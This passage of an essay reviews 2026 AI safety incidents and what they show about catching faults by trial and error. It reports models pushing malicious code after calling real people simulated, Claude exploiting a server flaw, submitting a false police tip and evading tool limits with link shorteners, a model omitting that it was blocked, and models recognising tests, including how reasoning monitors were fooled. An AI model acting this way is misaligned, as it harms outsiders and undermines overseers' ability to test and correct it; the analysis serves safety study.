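The model often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent of its answers it cited the year being 2026, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They think training may have favoured reasoning that helps finish a task, whether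 or not it is true, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence for this indirect.

The researchers also placed eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside its task:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
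| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A model can have a low attack rate for different reasons. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from zero to 7 to 32 percent, as one would expect if inability had restrained the weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

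Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic credits changes in training, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the newer models simply recognised the original test more often.

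Both explanations may be partly right. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment test. If a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and Mythos 5.1 would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5 did, then Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in about 99.5 percent of runs to score 0.3 percent. That is a very high rate, so some real improvement is plausible, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

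When Anthropic recreated one of its earlier incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models had hardly ever attacked in AISI's scenarios, which tested much the same fault. In Anthropic's simulations, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even so, the difference between 1 percent and 30 percent is a reason not to treat any one score as proof that a fault has been fixed.

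### Claude on real websites

Less dramatic behaviour took much longer to notice. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

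In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip through one of the forms, which was on a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

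Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the hacking incidents and says their effects were minimal. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents a repeat in those tests, but customers use Claude on live websites, so developers also need a model that stops when it meets a restriction.

Minor cases like this are the most useful evidence for trial and error because people can learn from them with little harm, but they are easy to miss. A police officer who deletes a strange message as spam prevents the harm but doesn't tell anyone that an AI system has a fault. At the pace METR measured, the best models' time horizon would have grown by almost half during those two months.

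### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI caught its next problem before release. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

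This is how both companies' plans are supposed to work. OpenAI also had to give up a nearly finished product while racing its competitors. A sceptic might reply that the tests caught an obvious fault and would have missed a subtler one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that the model scored about the same as the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its programming tool greatly reduced these omissions.

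The mixed result makes it hard to say whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, because a model that breaks fewer rules but reports fewer problems may be safer or may be harder to supervise. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows only that the new model was roughly as good as one already in use, and AISI had found that Astra attacked outsiders in about a third of its simulated runs.

### Stopping a fault and curing it

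London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened but took twenty months to repair. The AI cases have a similar gap between stopping the immediate problem and removing its cause:

| Case | Fault to notice | Notice to first remedy | State of the underlying fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 2 days | Less than a day (about 2 days to restore the old version) | Known since at least 2023; OpenAI promised new tests |
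| Mythos 5 at AISI | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Rarer in newer models, for disputed reasons |
| Claude's false police tip | About 2 months, including reporting | Internet access suspended by October | No demonstrated cure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Found before release | Release cancelled | Successor better on some tests, worse on others |

Developers can stop a model within hours only while they control the computers it runs on, and an agent that copied itself elsewhere would escape that control.

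Diagnosing faults is harder. The investigators of the Comet crashes put a whole aircraft in a water tank and found the crack. AI researchers have the great advantage of being able to replay an incident hundreds of times, but they often end up with a description of the model's behaviour and several possible causes. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning.

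### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 5 percent of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 19 percent. If a later version suspects 95 percent of them, they will measure 1 percent, although its behaviour outside tests has not changed.

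Tests can also exaggerate how dangerous a model would be in real use, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. But Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated and attacked them. OpenAI found signs in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic that models thought they were in a simulation, though the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

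AI models are becoming harder to test and monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model, described more signs of evaluation awareness than before. In December AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming harder for people to oversee.

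Researchers can respond by making tests more realistic, or by watching models in real use, where there is no test to recognise but somebody has to detect the bad behaviour. Anthropic checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents from its own tests. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Bowman's plan needs barriers that fail for different reasons, but this kind of biased reasoning can defeat two at once if one relies on what the model does under test and another on what it writes.

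### Faults in systems that people could still stop

The record supports trial and error more than its strongest critics might have expected. People survived all these failures, noticed them and usually stopped them, and companies turned several into new tests. The incidents of 2026 also fit Boaz Barak's prediction that if alignment were failing, it would cause increasingly serious accidents long before an irreversible one. AISI had never seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and Anthropic called its cases more severe than any it had reported before.

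Company leaders responded to these warnings. Wheatley writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. OpenAI said the industry could not "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", but released a stronger model two months later. The incidents changed companies' testing more than their pace of development.

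The record also contains only the faults that somebody found. Anthropic tried to address this by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. This result is more reassuring about obvious attacks on outside systems than about subtle faults, because Claude did much of the reviewing and the company had no list of what it might be missing.

More importantly, none of these systems could have prevented people from correcting it. AISI switched off the Mythos 5 runs, and no agent tried to break into the institute's other systems. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight. These cases are evidence that people can correct AI systems that do not or cannot resist. On a critical try, the system would be able to resist, and a delay of three days or two months could make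 correction impossible.

Bowman expects his plan's assumptions to fail once AI is much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such a system might get past the tests in ways no human would think of. He hopes that by then developers will have human-level AI systems to do much of the safety research, but developers would have to rely on the same tests to decide whether to trust those systems.
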